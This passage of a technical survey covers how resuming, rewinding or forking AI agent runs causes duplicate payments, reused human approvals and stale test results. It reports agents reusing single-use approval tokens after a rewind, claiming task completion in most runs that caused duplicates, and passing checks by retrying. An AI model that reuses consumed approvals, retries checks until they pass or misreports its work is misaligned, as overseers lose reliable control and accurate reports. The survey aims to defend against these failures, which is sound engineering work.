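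Most of these reports are GitHub issues and forum posts, so frameworks with more users tend to have more of them. Some are about other problems, such as the Cursor reports of an undo that reverted other agents' work and the n8n reports of ordinary retries that charged a card again. The survey also cites an "industry study" of LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK, which is Schneider's blog post for Diagrid, which sells an alternative. The survey is good evidence that people run into repeated tool calls across many frameworks, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or which framework is worst.

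Each of Khan's main tests of the frameworks is a short Python program with fixed inputs and no language model, so variation in a model's output can't cause a repeated effect. In the tests on durable storage, every effect adds a line to a ledger, a database separate from the one that holds the checkpoints. A restore doesn't change the ledger, so an effect that happens twice leaves two lines. To imitate a crash, Khan either raised an error in the program or killed the process at an exact point.

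When a LangGraph 1.2.9 run stopped at an interrupt and resumed with a person's answer, finished work did not run again. (Some 1.1 versions had failed this test.) When Khan killed the process instead, a finished task ran again on resume, even though LangGraph had already stored its result. This happened with both SQLite and Postgres as the checkpoint database.

Khan then tested whether the timing of the kill mattered. A workflow with two tasks saves five times, and Khan killed it once after each save. The resumed run repeated finished work after each of the first four kills, but not after the fifth, when the workflow was already complete. In a separate test with two parallel branches, the finished branch kept its result when the other raised an error and the same process retried, but not when the process died. A developer who tests recovery only by raising errors could therefore miss the problem.

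These results weaken the case for LangChain's advice to put every outside effect in its own task. In the earlier `transfer` and `notify` example, if the process were killed during `notify`, the restored agent could call the bank again even though LangGraph had stored the payment's result. Only the idempotency key would then prevent a second transfer.

CrewAI 1.15.2 has an error that is harder to see. Khan tested its Flows, which are sequences of methods that a developer writes. The first method added 1 to a counter and produced an outside effect, and the second added 10. When the second method crashed and Khan restored the flow from its checkpoint, the first method ran again. The counter still ended at the correct total of 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values, but the outside effect happened twice. If the first method charges a card, the customer pays twice even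 though the flow's state looks correct.

An older CrewAI mechanism, `@persist`, also repeated the first method but kept the saved counter, which ended at 12, so the duplicate at least left a visible error. The documentation for `@persist` doesn't say whether finished methods run again, while the checkpointing guide said they don't. Khan found the checkpoint problem in every CrewAI release tested from April to July 2026 that could restore a flow. The tests didn't cover crews, the teams of agents for which CrewAI makes its strongest claim about skipping finished tasks.

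Version 1.107.1 of the Python library pydantic-graph could not load its saved file after a crash inside a step, so it did not repeat that step's tool calls. It recovered normally if the process died between steps. If the crash came during a payment step, the payment would not go out twice, but somebody would have to check whether it had gone through and finish the job by hand. The library's 2.x versions have removed this way of saving runs.

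DBOS, the durable execution engine that LlamaIndex can run on, passed all of Khan's tests and didn't repeat a finished step after a kill. It took roughly three to five times as long as LangGraph's checkpointer to process a person's answer. Khan killed the DBOS process after it had recorded the step's result, so the test doesn't cover a crash that happens after a step changes something outside the agent but before DBOS records the result. Developers still need idempotency keys for that case.

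LangGraph has been updated since these tests. The notes for versions 1.2.20 to 1.2.24 in Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), all from November, list no fix for work repeated after a crash. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), which covers the larger releases, has no LangGraph entry on crash recovery after version 1.2.0 in May. That version added a way to stop a run at the end of its current super-step and save a checkpoint, which helps with planned restarts but not with a killed process. Only repeating Khan's tests would show whether a later release changed the behaviour without the notes describing it in these terms.

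### When the model invents a new reference

Framework makers usually advise developers to make tool calls safe to retry, which for a payment means sending an idempotency key. The key doesn't help if the model generates a new one for each request, as in the earlier ACRFence example.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this case using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, instead of an Anthropic model. The agent used simulated services, including a bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number. The checkpoint came after the agent had verified the details and before the irreversible action. The action happened twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

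Ten runs with one model are too few to estimate a rate, and the bank in the test had no other way to spot a duplicate. But the problem doesn't depend much on the model's ability, because no model can reproduce a random reference that the restore has removed from the conversation. The duplicates are also hard to find afterwards, because each has its own reference and looks like a separate, legitimate payment.

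Results from newer models support this explanation. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related problem. A request times out or returns an error, and the agent has to decide whether to send it again. There was no restore, so the agent could still see its first request. In one set of tests, every service accepted idempotency keys, and some timed-out requests took effect only later:

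| What the agent did when it retried | Retries | Share that caused a duplicate |
| - | - | - |
| Sent the same key again | 432 | 0% |
| Had sent no key the first time | 56 | 68% |
| Made up a new key | 2 | 100% |

Current models reliably reuse a key that is in their context. They made up a new one in only two cases, for instance by adding "retry1" to the end of the old key. A restored agent often doesn't have the old key, so the program around the model has to supply it.

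### Deriving the key outside the model

The program can calculate the key from facts that are the same before and after a restore:

$$k = H(\text{run}, \text{step}, n)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string and always gives the same string for the same input. The other parts are an identifier for the run, the name of the step, and a number $n$ that separates intended repetitions of the step, such as two instalments on one invoice. In LangGraph, with a counter called `payments_made` added to the state, the payment node might look like this:

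```python
from hashlib import sha256

def effect_key(*parts):
    return sha256("/".join(map(str, parts)).encode()).hexdigest()

def pay(state, config):
    run = config["configurable"]["thread_id"]        # "invoice-17"
    n = state["payments_made"]                       # 0 before the first payment
    payment_id = bank.pay(state["amount"],
                          idempotency_key=effect_key(run, "pay", n))
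    return {"payment_id": payment_id, "payments_made": n + 1}
```

If the process dies after the transfer, the resumed run reads the same thread identifier and counter from the checkpoint, so it calculates the same key. The bank finds the earlier request and returns its result, P-881, without moving the money again. This also solves the tracking problem, because the agent recovers the identifier that the crash erased.

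Each part of the key has to be the same after a restore. The `thread_id` is, but an identifier that the program creates each time it starts will change. The counter has to be inside the checkpoint so that the restore returns it to its saved value. A count of attempts kept outside the checkpoint would increase with each retry and produce a new key.

A simpler approach is to generate a random key in one step, save it in a checkpoint, and use it in the next step. This protects against a crash during the payment, but not against a rewind to before the key existed, because the replay would generate a different key. A calculated key works in both cases.

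It also works for a fork. If the user goes back to just after approval to correct the folder name, the fork calculates the same key and gets the original payment's result. But if the user also changes the amount to $450, the fork sends the old key with a different request. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and rejects a repeated key if the details have changed, so the fork would stop with an error. A person could then decide whether to ask for a partial refund. If the user wants a second payment, the program needs a new key, for example one that includes a name for the branch. The defence proposed in ACRFence uses a second model to tell a repeat from a deliberate change.

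Other published designs calculate the key from the content of the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the full details of the request and the current time period. This catches quick, identical retries. After a restore, however, the key changes if the model words the payment's description differently or if the next time period has begun.

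*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids the first problem by building each key only from fields that the tool's designer selects, such as the supplier and the amount. By default, the tool stores each key for 24 hours and returns the stored result if the call is repeated, so a rewind two days later could still cause a second payment. If the selected fields don't include an identifier such as an invoice number, the tool could also treat the second of two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier on one day as a repeat.

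A key based on the step needs a workflow with named steps, which coding assistants and other free-running agents don't have. A call's position in the sequence is a poor substitute. If the restored agent looks up one more detail before paying, the payment becomes its ninth call instead of its eighth, and the key changes. It is safer to base the key on what the payment is for, such as the invoice number used in the earlier `transfer` task. This also catches a duplicate if someone starts a new run for the same invoice. For instalments, the key would need the instalment number too.

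Li recommends that the program keep one key for each intended effect and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. In Li's tests, agents had to attach the keys themselves, but making keys available for every action that needed them still reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. When a program attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once. Li tested timeouts and similar faults, not restores. Leaving the keys to the model would probably work less well after a restore.

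### When the service ignores keys

Many services don't support idempotency keys. If a service ignores the key, it treats a repeated request as a new one, so the program has to check whether the action has already happened before trying it again. In the invoice workflow, `pay` would first search the bank's records for a payment with this invoice number and send the money only if it found none.

When a request took effect but the confirmation got lost, the six strongest models in Li's tests usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying, and caused duplicates in only 0.5% of cases. The two weakest models in the pooled results caused them in 18%. But the agents in these tests saw a timeout, which signaled that something had gone wrong. A restored agent may have no error message in its context and no reason to check, so the payment code should do the check itself.

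A lookup can also miss an earlier request, because some services take a while to show new records. Among agents that checked before sending a request again, 13.4% caused a duplicate when the service's records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were immediately up to date. The problem is worse when the first request is still on its way. The records then correctly show that nothing has happened yet, but if the agent sends the request again, both will eventually take effect. The same six models caused duplicates in 56% of these cases.

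Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this in general. Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$, and consider two possibilities: the service never received it, or the service will carry it out at $t_0 + \delta$. New records take up to $\lambda$ to appear. To finish the job in the first case, the agent must send the request again at some point, say within a time $T$ of the timeout. But if

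$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then everything the agent can observe up to that point is the same in both cases. It therefore sends the request again in the second case too, and the supplier gets two payments.

Waiting before the lookup helps only if the developer knows the longest possible delay. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour got 84% right, and its average run took 50 minutes. Under the same delays, a program that attached keys got 94% right in a minute and a half. An automatic restart seconds after a crash is therefore riskier than a rewind the next morning, when the bank has most likely finished processing the first request.

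When a service offered no lookup, agents in Li's tests asked a human operator in 87% of cases where something had gone wrong, and the duplicate rate was 13%. For services with a lookup but no keys, the duplicate rate was around 30%, because agents relied on a lookup that didn't show delayed requests. So if a program can neither send a key nor get a reliable answer from the service, it should stop and ask a person before repeating anything irreversible. Another option is a gated commit, which delays the effect until the step that requested it is certain not to be rolled back.

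In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a company can't rely on the agent's report to find duplicate payments. It has to compare its invoices with the bank's records.

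## Human approvals after a resume, rewind or fork

When the invoice workflow crashed during the payment, its checkpoint already contained the manager's approval. The resumed run therefore skipped the approval step and paid the invoice again under the same approval. The manager might have noticed a second request for the same invoice, but the workflow never sent one.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems used some form of human approval during a run. After a restore, the usefulness of an approval depends on where the system stores the human's answer and whether it can tell a new answer from an old one.

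### How an interrupt works

In LangGraph, a node asks for approval by calling a function named `interrupt`. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes what happens next:

1. LangGraph stops the run, saves its state and passes the question to the program that started the run. The program shows it to a person.
2. The run waits, for days if necessary.
3. When the person answers, the program calls the graph again with the same `thread_id` and the answer.
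4. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of stopping, and the node continues to the *gated* step, the one that needed approval.

Pending approvals seem to reliably survive the process being killed. Khan killed the process in each of three frameworks while a run was waiting for an answer. Each time, the question was preserved, and the gated step ran once when the answer came.

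Running the node again from its first line causes more trouble. Suppose a developer puts the whole payment into one node:

```python
def approve_and_pay(state):
    euros = convert(state["amount"])                              # runs again on resume
    mail.send(MANAGER, f"Please approve a payment of €{euros}")   # runs again on resume
    answer = interrupt({"invoice": state["number"], "euros": euros})
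    if answer == "approved":
        return {"payment_id": bank.pay(euros)}
```

The manager gets the email on Friday and approves €430 on Monday, by which time the exchange rate has moved. The resumed node converts the amount again, sends the manager a second email and pays €436, which nobody approved. Splitting the node prevents this:

```python
def prepare(state):
    euros = convert(state["amount"])
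    mail.send(MANAGER, f"Please approve a payment of €{euros}")
    return {"euros": euros}

def approve(state):
    return {"answer": interrupt({"invoice": state["number"], "euros": state["euros"]})}

def pay(state):
    if state["answer"] == "approved":
        return {"payment_id": bank.pay(state["euros"])}
```

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after `prepare`, so the resumed run doesn't repeat it, and `pay` uses the amount that the manager saw. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a team that got duplicate log lines on every resume complained that splitting nodes was "ceremony forced by the runtime".

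A saved value can also be out of date. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the step that makes a change. If the new value differs from the one the manager saw, the program should request approval again, since the earlier approval covered only the old value.

Two other coding mistakes can undermine an approval. The first is catching every exception. LangGraph pauses a node by raising an exception, so such code also catches the pause, and the run doesn't stop for approval. The second is changing which questions a node includes when it runs again, because LangGraph matches saved answers to questions by position. Suppose a node has two questions, "Add this supplier?" and then "Pay this supplier?" If it skips the first when it runs again because the supplier is now on file, the manager's "yes" to adding the supplier counts as a "yes"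 to paying.

### Pending approvals in other agents

The OpenAI Agents SDK resumes at the interrupted tool call, so it doesn't repeat the whole step. But it stores the approvals given so far in the saved run, so loading an older copy should restore the ones saved in that copy.

Khan tested a restore with this SDK, but without a pending approval. An agent charged a customer once, and a new process then restored the saved session. The agent did not charge the customer again in any of 40 runs with each of two small OpenAI models. The restored conversation still contained the completed charge, which a rewind to an earlier point would have removed.

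Claude Code asks for permission within the session, but its checkpoints are at user prompts, so a user can rewind only to the prompt that led to a permission question, not to the question itself. The agent then has to propose the tool call again and may propose a different one, whereas Gemini CLI restores the pending call. Approvals in Claude Code can also go wrong without a rewind. The survey of user reports by Zheng, Yang and colleagues includes a report of Claude Code calling tools twice after the user gave permission.

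According to LangChain, interrupts in LangGraph are "always re-triggered during time travel". This applies only to interrupts that come after the chosen checkpoint, because LangGraph doesn't rerun earlier nodes. LangGraph prompts the manager again if a user goes back to before `approve`, but not if the user goes back to just after it, because the answer is already in the saved state. In a workflow that asks several questions, forking between two of them repeats only the later ones.

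### A retry and a fork can look the same

Suppose the manager has answered "approved" and the payment has gone through, and then a second "approved" arrives for the same question. It could be a *retry*, where the network or a repeated click sent the first answer again. Or it could be a fork, where the user deliberately went back and wants the later steps to run again on a new branch.

Khan's paper sets out a demand for each case:

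- A duplicate of an old answer must do nothing.
- An answer on a fork must take effect on its own branch, whether or not it matches the earlier one.

Khan proves that no system can meet both demands if the request doesn't indicate which case it belongs to. Imagine two situations that are identical in everything the framework can observe: the saved state, the clock, the message and all the messages before it. In one the second "approved" is a retry, and in the other it is a fork. The framework has the same information in both, so it runs the gated step with the same probability $p$ in both. It is right about the retry only if it doesn't run the step, and right about the fork only if it does. Therefore

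$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{retry}) + P(\text{right} \mid \text{fork}) \le (1 - p) + p = 1$$

A framework that always behaves the same way ($p = 0$ or $p = 1$) fails every time in one of the two cases, and one that chooses at random fails at least half the time in one of them. Saving more state or using a better model doesn't help, because the framework still can't determine what the sender intended.

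The request therefore has to indicate whether it is a retry or a fork. A retry can reuse the original request's identifier, a fork can have its own flag, or the framework can reserve a separate command for forks. The proof also assumes that both retries and forks that repeat an answer can happen. If the surrounding system never delivers a message twice, or forbids such forks, the framework doesn't need to distinguish between them.

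DBOS makes the distinction explicit by having a separate command for forking from a recorded step and by accepting an idempotency key in its command for delivering an answer. It met both demands in Khan's tests. LlamaIndex also met them when the program restored two copies of a saved run and answered "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Each copy followed its own answer.

### When a second answer gets the first answer's result

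The proof is about two identical answers. A different answer should be easier to handle, since it can't be a copy of the first. It may call for a fork, or it may be a late reply from a second manager, which should have no effect.

Khan tested how LangGraph 1.2.9 handles a second, different answer to the same interrupt. The test program stopped at an interrupt, recorded the checkpoint and answered "true", then sent "false" to the same checkpoint. The second call returned the result for "true", with no error. The same thing happened with all three storage options and in each of five releases, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

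A live version of the test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agents with a tool that needed approval. After the first approval, the tool ran once. When Khan then sent an edited decision to the same checkpoint, the agent followed the first decision and ran the tool again with the old value. This happened in all 40 runs with each model. A newer model wouldn't change the result, because LangGraph substitutes the first decision for the edited one before the model receives anything.

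That outcome is wrong either way. If the second answer was a stray message, the tool shouldn't have run again, and if it was a fork, the tool should have used the new value. In the invoice workflow, a manager who approved $500, then went back and approved only $450, could send the supplier another $500.

Khan found the cause in LangGraph's source code. LangGraph stores the second answer, but when it prepares the node, it uses the answer already attached to that checkpoint. The rule exists so that repeated deliveries of the same answer have the same result, but it also prevents a new answer from replacing the old one.

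A developer using the JavaScript version of LangGraph ran into this too. The thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume* describes how the developer responded to an interrupt with the question "What is 1 + 1", then went back and changed it to "What is 2+2". The agent still answered the first question. Another user suggested using the interrupt's identifier to send the new question to that specific interrupt, but this didn't help.

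### Do the documentation and the fixes contradict this?

LangChain's rule that time travel always asks again seems to contradict Khan's result, but they concern different requests. Khan's program went back and answered in a single request, by sending an answer directly to an old checkpoint. In the procedure that LangChain documents for its server, the program first continues from the old checkpoint with no input, which creates a fork. The run then stops at the interrupt again, and the program answers there. In the Python library, changing the manager's decision on a fork takes three calls:

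```python
before_approve = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("approve",))

fork = graph.update_state(before_approve.config, {"folder": "2026"})
graph.invoke(None, fork)                          # stops at approve again
graph.invoke(Command(resume="rejected"), fork)    # delivers the new answer
```

The fork has no earlier answer attached, so the new answer takes effect. But Khan points out that LangChain also presented an old checkpoint's identifier as a way to start a branch, so a developer could reasonably expect the single request to work.

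LangGraph's developers have fixed related problems. LangChain announced in March 2026 that replays in version 1.1.0 no longer reuse old answers. In April, LangGraph developer Sydney Runkle (2026) proposed another change, *fix: time travel when going back to interrupt node*. Going back to an interrupt inside a subgraph had created no new checkpoint, so the next answer went to the end of the original run. With the change, LangGraph creates the fork before taking the next answer. NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.7* lists the change. But Khan found the single-request failure in 1.1.10 and 1.2.9, so neither change fixed it.

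A more relevant change came on 5 November. According to Releasebot, version 1.2.20 gives every interrupt its own identifier and adds a strict mode that rejects stale answers. Strict mode would probably turn Khan's failure into an error, which is much better than silently acting on the wrong answer. Developers have to turn strict mode on, and Khan's published tests used an older version.

The forum thread also suggests entering the new answer by hand with `update_state`. This is fine for a chat message the user has just typed. But using it for an approval skips the question, and the history then contains a decision that may have come from a program.

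### One approval delivered several times at once

LangGraph correctly ignores a duplicate answer that arrives after the run has finished, although it doesn't notify the sender. This protection fails when duplicates arrive together, which could happen if a manager double-clicks a button or two servers pick up the same message.

Khan started several processes that shared one database and had each deliver the same approval to the same waiting run. The tests used 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes, four different spreads of arrival times up to 25 milliseconds, and two databases, SQLite and Postgres. Each combination was tested ten times, for a total of 400 trials. The action awaiting approval should have happened once per trial, but it happened 2,628 times in all. Of the 2,640 deliveries, 99.5% triggered it. When 16 processes started together, the action happened 16 times in every trial.

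The cause is a gap between reading and recording. Each process reads that the run is waiting for an answer, and LangGraph doesn't reliably record that someone has answered until the gated step ends. Every delivery that arrives in the meantime therefore finds the question still open. Khan confirmed this by varying how long the gated step took, with four processes delivering the approval. One action per run would be 25% of deliveries:

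| Length of gated step | Arrivals together | Spread over 0.1 s | Spread over 0.5 s | Spread over 1 s | Spread over 3 s |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Almost none | 100% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

*Share of deliveries that triggered the gated action (SQLite).*

A slow payment service or a model call inside the gated step therefore makes duplicates more likely. Two processes on separate machines also duplicated the action in all ten runs when the step took five seconds. If the processes carried different answers, both took effect, so one manager's approval and another's simultaneous refusal could both go through. Afterwards, the saved state contains only one branch, and the duplicate appears only in records kept elsewhere.

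These figures come from deliberately simultaneous deliveries, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A payment with an idempotency key based on the invoice number would also be safe from this, because every process would send the same key. An email or a deletion usually has no such protection.

Khan fixes this by making each process claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the step. The database accepts only one claim, so every other process gets an error. An early version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, but LangGraph does that while the step is already running, so the error came after the duplicate action. The working version makes the claim when a process reads the waiting checkpoint. With this version, the action happened once per run with both databases, and also across two machines.

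Khan offers this as an option in a package called REMIT. It is off by default because LangGraph reads a checkpoint the same way whether a program is resuming the run or only inspecting it. With the option on, a dashboard that displays waiting runs could use up the approval unless its developer marks the request as an inspection. LangGraph's November release notes don't cover simultaneous deliveries.

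### Approvals that reappear

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a person's earlier answer. LangGraph saves the invoice approval as the word "approved" in the workflow's state. If a user forks from the checkpoint just after `approve` and changes the amount from $500 to $5,000, the workflow pays $5,000 without a new approval, because nothing in the checkpoint links "approved" to $500.

Some companies use stronger approvals, in which a separate service issues a *token* that the agent must present when it acts. A single-use token should become worthless after its first use. Zheng, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that gets a manager's token to delete one customer's data and deletes it. Someone then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval:

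| | After the approval | After the deletion | After the rewind |
| - | - | - | - |
| Agent's conversation | Contains an unused token | Contains the token and its use | Contains a token that looks unused |
| Customer's data | Present | Deleted | Deleted |

If the agent's next task is to delete a different customer's data, it has a token that looks like a valid approval. The token's digital signature proves that the manager issued it, but the signature stays valid after the token is used, so a service that checks only the signature can accept the token again. This happened in 2 of 2 attempts in the ACRFence experiment. When the service also kept a list of used tokens, it refused every reuse.

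Two attempts are too few to estimate how often agents would do this, but they show that the restored agent may present the token again. The service's part in the failure doesn't depend on the model.

A list of used tokens has to be stored where a restore can't reverse it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program from HashiCorp that stores passwords and other secrets. A user had taken a snapshot of Vault's database using a single-use token. When the database was restored from that snapshot, the token was back, and the user couldn't revoke it.

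### Tying an approval to one action

A record of use stops an approval from working twice, but the approval could still be used for the wrong action the first time. This could happen in the $5,000 example if the user forked before the original payment, when the approval really was unused. So the approval also has to identify the action it is for.

When a customer confirms an online payment with a code, European payment rules require the bank to link that code to the amount and recipient the customer sees. Changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. A program that the agent can't modify hashes the proposed tool call, the person approves that hash, and the program runs only the call that matches it.

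For an agent that can rewind and fork, the hash should cover a few more facts:

$$h = H(\text{action}, \text{target}, \text{details}, \text{branch}, \text{expiry})$$

The action, target and details prevent an approval to pay $500 from covering $5,000, or one customer's deletion from covering another's. The branch matters because a fork may change the facts behind the decision without changing the payment. For example, a manager might approve a payment only because the purchase order matches the invoice, and someone might then correct the purchase order on the fork so that the two no longer match. The expiry time limits how long an unused approval in an old checkpoint remains valid. The program must compare it with the current time, not a time from the saved state.

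Using the `effect_key` hash function from the payment example, the check might look like this:

```python
def use_approval(approval_id, action, branch):
    approval = approvals.get(approval_id)      # from the approval service, not the agent's state
    if approval.digest != effect_key(*action, branch, approval.expires):
        raise AskAgain("not the action that was approved")
    if time.time() > approval.expires:
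        raise AskAgain("the approval has expired")
    ledger.execute("INSERT INTO used_approvals (id) VALUES (?)", (approval_id,))
```

The `action` contains everything the manager saw, such as the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. The last line records the use in a database outside the recovery boundary, where `id` is a unique key. If the approval has been used before, the database rejects the entry and the function stops with an error. If deliveries are simultaneous, the database accepts only one of them. The gated step has to call this function after the interrupt and immediately before it acts.

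A crash can still happen after the program records the approval as used but before it takes the action. To recover from this, the program can store the action's idempotency key with the approval and let the resumed run reuse the approval only with that key. Without a key, it has to check with the service whether the action happened or ask the manager again.

LangChain gives similar advice for companies that approve work in a separate system. The workflow should submit the job there, save the job's identifier in a checkpoint and pause. When the run resumes, the workflow should look up the decision in that system, because the answer it receives on resuming means only that somebody has come back. A changed request needs a new job and a new decision. A rewound checkpoint then contains a reference to the approval, and the other system still has the approval's current status.

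Kodathala and colleagues built a full version of this design, in which the manager's phone signs the hash. Over 27,108 scripted trials and 609 test cases from an existing benchmark for agents, it blocked every attempt to change an approved action, reuse an approval or exceed an approval's limits. Approvals with no link to the action blocked none of these attempts. The researchers also examined ten existing agent runtimes and could measure how firmly eight of them tied approvals to actions. In four of those eight, the program that resumed the run, an added piece of code or the stored history could change what ran after the approval.

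The person approving a tool call also has to see the same details the hash covers. If the agent writes the approval question, that person approves the agent's description, which may leave something out. Kodathala and colleagues therefore have the program generate the question from the tool call.

### How often to ask again

Each of these conditions produces more approval requests. A manager who has to approve the same invoice after each rewind may stop reading the requests, and an approval given without reading offers little protection. When Kodathala and colleagues sent an approver many requests in a row, a wrong action got through in 45 to 60% of cases, even with their design. The approver was a computer model of a person, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the problem is already known from login prompts on phones. None of the seven runtimes where they could measure this limited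 the number of requests within a run.

LangGraph's rule errs on the side of asking. It repeats a question after a rewind even if nothing relevant has changed. A program with a record of approvals can be more selective:

- If the same action has already happened under this approval, the program returns the recorded result. A user who goes back to correct the folder for a receipt doesn't need a new decision about the payment.
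- If the approval is unused, still in date and matches the action and branch, the program goes ahead.
- In any other case it asks, and the question should include what has changed and what has already happened. "Approve $450 to this supplier? This invoice was paid on Monday ($500)" is much more useful than repeating the original request.

A broader approval can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Kodathala and colleagues let a person give an approval that leaves some details open within a limit, covers a fixed number of uses and expires at a set time. For example, a manager could approve up to three payments to one supplier this week, each under $600. The count of uses must also be stored outside the state that is rewound, or each rewind would restore all three uses.

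Some systems let a language model answer approval requests instead of a person. In tests with 15 current models, the models caught 98% of bad requests when the request text came from the tool call, and 30% when it was the agent's own description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, although most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material. A model could reasonably handle repeated requests after a rewind and leave new or irreversible actions to a person.

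Asking for approval on every branch is impractical when an agent explores many of them. A tree search may go back dozens of times, and a manager wouldn't answer dozens of questions about work the agent will mostly discard. It makes more sense to let the branches run without outside effects and ask for approval once, on the branch the agent selects.

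## Whether earlier checks still hold after a restore

Besides approvals, an agent can carry other facts across a restore, such as a passed test, a clean security scan, or a list of people who may read a document. Each fact was true of something at a particular moment, and a restore can replace that thing while keeping the record of the fact.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in a payment program. The agent repairs `totals.py`, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. It then reorganises the file in a way the developer dislikes, so the developer restores only the files from a checkpoint made before the repair. The rounding error is back on disk, but the conversation still contains the message that all tests passed. If the developer asks for a release, the agent may rely on that message and publish the faulty version without testing again.

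The restore worked as designed here. Claude Code and Cline both offer this kind of restore, and Cline recommends it when the conversation is productive but a code change broke something.

Agents make the same mistake without a restore. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested agents on engineering simulations, found 15 cases (6% of the failed submissions it classified) in which an agent changed its code after testing and submitted it without testing again. In those runs, the agent's history shows the edit after the test, but when a restore changes the files, the conversation may contain no later edit to suggest that the test result is out of date.

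### Execution continuity

This restore broke what Wu and colleagues call *execution continuity*, which requires that the facts an agent carries across a restore could all have held together in one uninterrupted run. A restore can break it by producing an impossible combination, such as a passing result for a file that still has the error. It can also produce a state that looks normal but allows a step that an uninterrupted run would not. For example, a restore could return an invoice that the agent has already paid to approved and unpaid, an ordinary state in the invoice workflow, and the agent could then pay it again.

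The idea comes from research on secure hardware. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) studies small protected programs, such as a password checker, that rely on an untrusted computer to store their data. The computer can't read or alter the data, but it can return an old copy. *Memoir* requires that an old copy never put the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid route. It enforces this by keeping a summary of the program's past inputs in protected memory and allowing only safe repeats after a crash.

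Agent systems can't use that solution unchanged, because a user who rewinds wants to restore an old copy and usually wants the agent to do something different from there. The system therefore has to allow the restore and then work out which of the agent's facts are still true.

### Five ways a restore breaks continuity

Wu and colleagues divide the failures into five classes, and a single restore can show several of them at once.

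A checkpoint may leave out *internal state* that the agent needs. Suppose an agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that specifies what servers should run. The framework saves `validated=true`, but the checkpoint doesn't cover the temporary folder that holds the manifest. After a crash, the machine rebuilds the folder from its original template, the framework restores `validated=true`, and the agent deploys a manifest that nobody has validated. The omitted state can also be newer than the checkpoint, like the misfiled receipt that stayed in its folder when the invoice workflow was rewound.

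A restore can also combine parts from different moments, even if the checkpoint system saves all of them. Suppose one agent collects sales figures and another writes a summary that quotes them. After a restore, the summary is still there, but the collecting agent is back at a point before it looked up the figures. It looks them up again and gets corrected numbers, which no longer match the summary. Wu and colleagues apply a rule from distributed computing: if the saved state includes an event, it must also include any earlier event in the covered parts that led to it. The rounding-error example breaks this rule because the restored files don't contain the repair that made the tests pass.

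The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. For example, an agent saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. A restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to the former employee.

A replay may turn out differently from the original run. Suppose a release agent tests a program by running a random selection of its tests. One of them exposes a defect, but the process dies before saving the result. After the restore, the agent draws another selection, which happens to omit that test, and releases the program. Both test runs were legitimate, but the restore replaced an unfavourable result with a favourable one. A replay can also take a different path and reuse an approval or a test result that belonged to the original path.

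Finally, the agent may have caused an *outside effect that its restored state doesn't record*. Suppose an agent confirms that only staff can open a shared folder, then gives a contractor access at a user's request. The user then rewinds the agent to a checkpoint between the two steps. The contractor still has access, but the agent's state contains only the earlier finding. If the agent is next asked to upload salary data that only staff should see, it has no reason to check the folder again.

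### Comparing saved state with the present

Wu and colleagues express the condition for the outside world as a function $\Gamma$. It takes a piece of saved state $\sigma$ and a state of the outside world $W$, and returns 1 if the judgments and assumptions in $\sigma$ hold in $W$, and 0 if they don't. A restore fails in this way when

$$\Gamma(\sigma, W_{\text{then}}) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \Gamma(\sigma, W_{\text{now}}) = 0$$

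where $W_{\text{then}}$ is the outside world when the system saved the checkpoint. The condition doesn't require the world to have stood still. If someone joins the company after the checkpoint, the saved list is incomplete, but everyone on it may still receive the documents. If someone leaves, $\Gamma$ becomes 0.

No general program computes $\Gamma$, because each fact depends on different things. A program can check whether a staff directory has changed since Friday more easily than it can check whether a supplier is still trustworthy. None of the twelve checkpoint systems that Wu and colleagues examined had a general way to recheck such assumptions when restoring a checkpoint.

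### Repeating a check until it passes

The release agent was lucky once. If it can go back and run the check again after each failure, it will probably get lucky eventually. Let $q$ be the probability that a random check misses a defect, so that faulty code passes. The check catches the defect with probability $1 - q$, and all of $n$ independent runs catch it with probability $(1 - q)^n$. The probability that the faulty code passes at least once is therefore

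$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. If the agent can try ten times and stop at the first pass, a check that catches the defect 90% of the time on each try will let it through about 65% of the time.

| Runs | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ |
| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
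| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |

*Probability that faulty code passes at least once.*

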